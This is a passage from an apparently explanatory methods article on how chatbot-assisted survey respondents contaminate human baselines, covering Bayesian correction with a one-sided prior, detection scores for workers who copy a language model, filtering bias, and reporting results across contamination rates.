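A panel recruited by random sampling is easier to enlarge and should contain fewer professional respondents, but its members can still consult a chatbot. A researcher should assume that its contamination rate is low but not zero.

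Surveys from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contain no answers written by it and can be large and representative, but opinions change. If 38% of people said "acceptable" in 2015 and 45% do now, the increase could be a real change in opinion, contamination or both.

Comparing many items can help separate contamination from real changes in opinion. Contamination at a constant rate shifts each result in proportion to the model's pull on that item, but real changes need not. If real changes have a standard deviation of 4 points across items and the model's pull has a standard deviation of 30 points, comparing 20 items can estimate the contamination rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. This is precise enough to detect a rate of 10%, but not 1%.

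Even a clear pattern could have another cause. If a model trained on recent text reflects the latest opinions, real changes in opinion since 2015 would also move survey answers toward the model's. Spiro faced a similar problem with the Metaculus forecasts.

### Combining an anchor with online panels

A researcher doesn't have to choose between a small clean sample and large panels that may be contaminated. A *hierarchical model*, which estimates the common baseline and the differences between samples together, can use both. For panel *k* it could take the form

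p_k = f + (g − f)ε_k + u_k + e_k, with ε_k ≥ 0

Here *u_k* is the panel's ordinary difference from the population, which can be positive or negative, and *e_k* is sampling error. The researcher sets ε to zero for the anchor. The usual random-effects model leaves out the term in ε_k.

The condition that ε_k cannot be negative is a *one-sided prior*. A prior is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which values are plausible. This one allows contamination to move a result only toward the model. The researcher must also specify how large the shift is likely to be. One option is a half-normal distribution, which rules out shifts away from the model and makes small shifts more likely than large ones.

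For a simple version of this calculation, suppose an anchor of about 200 people reports 39% on item A, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The pooled panels report 45%, with a standard error of 0.7 points, and ordinary differences between panels are negligible. Weighting by precision alone would give 44.8%, with almost no weight on the anchor. With a half-normal prior whose scale is 5 points, the model estimates a shift of about 4.5 points and a human share of 40.5%. The standard error of that share is about 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 for the anchor alone.

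Knowing the direction matters more when chance puts the anchor above the online result. If the anchor had been 48%, a prior that allowed shifts in either direction would give a human share of about 47%, implying that contamination had lowered the online result. The one-sided prior would give about 43.5%.

The one-sided prior can introduce bias because it always moves the baseline away from the model, even when the panels are clean. Without an anchor, the half-normal prior above would lower the 45% to about 41%, and the data would neither support nor contradict the change. A researcher using a platform where the contamination rate appears to be near 1% should choose a scale of about half a point for item A, not 5 points. Researchers also need to check how the result changes with the scale, especially if the anchor is small.

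### Scoring individual respondents

Some methods try to identify the contaminated answers, even on closed questions. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) scores each worker by whether their answers agree with other people's in ways that a language model's answers do not explain.

The researcher first has a model answer every question and groups the questions by the model's answers. To score a worker, the method compares one of their answers with a randomly chosen colleague's answer to the same question, then with that colleague's answer to a different question from the same group. The score is the average rate of agreement on the same question minus the average rate on different questions.

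For example, suppose a model calls a group of actions acceptable, and 80% of people agree with it on half of them but 20% agree on the other half. Two careful workers judging the same action give the same answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). When they judge different actions from the group, their answers match 50% of the time, so a careful worker scores the difference, 0.18. Someone who copies the model always answers "acceptable" and matches a careful worker 50% of the time in both comparisons, so they score zero.

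Zhang and colleagues prove two main results. The first covers workers who combine their own judgement with a model's answers in any way, but it requires the researcher's model to account for nearly all the resemblance between different cheaters' answers, and between those answers and the truth. The second covers only workers who judge some questions honestly and copy or guess on the rest. It requires that, after allowing for the model's answers, two careful workers resemble each other more than a cheater resembles either a careful worker or another cheater.

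The researchers tested these conditions with five language models on two kinds of task. In one, workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, labellers had compared pairs of chatbot responses to 10,461 prompts. The stricter condition generally failed, because two sets of answers from the same model still resembled each other after the researchers allowed for a third set. The weaker condition held when the cheaters and the researcher used the same model. When the models differed, the cheaters' answers often kept a much stronger resemblance to people's answers. When the cheaters' model is unknown, the researchers suggest scoring each worker against several models and keeping the lowest score.

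Zhang and colleagues tested detection by replacing some workers with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common answer. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a genuine worker scores higher than a cheater. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Task | Agreement score that ignores the model's answers | Score that allows for them |
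|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred chatbot response | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The new score was slightly better on three of the tasks and much better on preferences, which are closest to survey opinions. It also performed better with difficult mixtures of cheaters. In the worst tenth of the preference trials, the older score fell to 0.43 or lower, which is worse than guessing, while the new one fell to 0.77 or lower. Older methods can do better when few workers copy a model or when each uses a different model.

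This method would probably work less well in an ordinary survey. The cheaters were simulated, and those using GPT-4 copied it on every question. Respondents who only adjust their own view after reading a chatbot's answer would be harder to detect. Workers also answered about 73 questions each on the first task and 180 on the second, whereas the survey described at the start asked each person to rate eight scenarios, which is too few for a reliable score.

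### Removing people who agree with the model

Even with enough questions, some genuine workers scored below the average cheater. Suppose that scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread and that the AUC is 0.85. A cutoff that removes 80% of cheaters would then also remove about 27% of genuine respondents. Filtering would lower a contamination rate of 10% to about 3%. This would be worthwhile if the genuine respondents removed were typical of the rest.

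A filter based on survey answers probably cannot distinguish people who sincerely agree with the model on nearly every question from people who copy it, because both give the same answers. Removing both groups also removes real agreement from the human baseline.

The effect can be large. Suppose 900 of 1,000 respondents are unaided, and 360 of them (40%) say "acceptable" on item A. A filter based on answers to other questions removes all 100 assisted respondents. It also removes 20% of the unaided people who say "acceptable" and 5% of the rest, because people who agree with the model on one question tend to agree with it on others. That leaves 288 "acceptable" answers out of 801, or 36%. The true gap is 50 points. The contaminated data understated it at 45, and the filtered data overstate it at 54.

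The filter would also turn 40% into 36% in a clean panel. At a contamination rate of 1%, the unfiltered result is only half a point too high, so filtering would replace that error with one eight times as large.

A researcher can measure this damage by applying the filter to an anchor or to data from before 2022. Nobody in those samples copied a chatbot, so any change in the results is bias from the filter. Signs of chatbot use other than an answer's content, such as typing patterns, are less likely to single out people who agree with the model. Looking for the same accounts across many studies could also help, since a small number of heavy users produced most of the assisted submissions on Prolific.

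### Reporting results across contamination rates

Each of these methods needs an assumption that the researcher can only partly check to produce a baseline. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* therefore calls for analyses that show how sensitive results are to contamination, along with a minimum reporting checklist. For a comparison between people and models, this means reporting the human baseline and the agreement gap at several plausible contamination rates, including zero.

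Suppose a study reports that 63% of people rate item C "acceptable". Model 1 gives that rating in 90% of its answers and Model 2 in 34%. The table assumes that assisted respondents' chatbots answer as Model 1 does.

| Contamination rate | Human baseline | Gap for Model 1 | Gap for Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0% | 27.0 | 29.0 |
| 0.01 | 62.7% | 27.3 | 28.7 |
| 0.05 | 61.6% | 28.4 | 27.6 |
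| 0.10 | 60.0% | 30.0 | 26.0 |
| 0.15 | 58.2% | 31.8 | 24.2 |

The uncorrected survey answers place Model 1 closer to people, but the order reverses if the contamination rate exceeds about 3.6%. The study should report that threshold. Readers can then accept the original ranking if they think the panel's rate is near 1%, but should reject it if they think the rate is near 10%.

The study should also say where its range of rates comes from and whether those rates refer to people, submissions or answers to the item itself. Publishing the chatbots' answers, with the models and prompts that produced them, would let others repeat the calculation for chatbots that respondents are more likely to have used. The study should also report sampling error at every rate, because the two models' gaps differ by only 2 points at a rate of zero, and a one-point error in the human baseline would be enough to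 make them equal.
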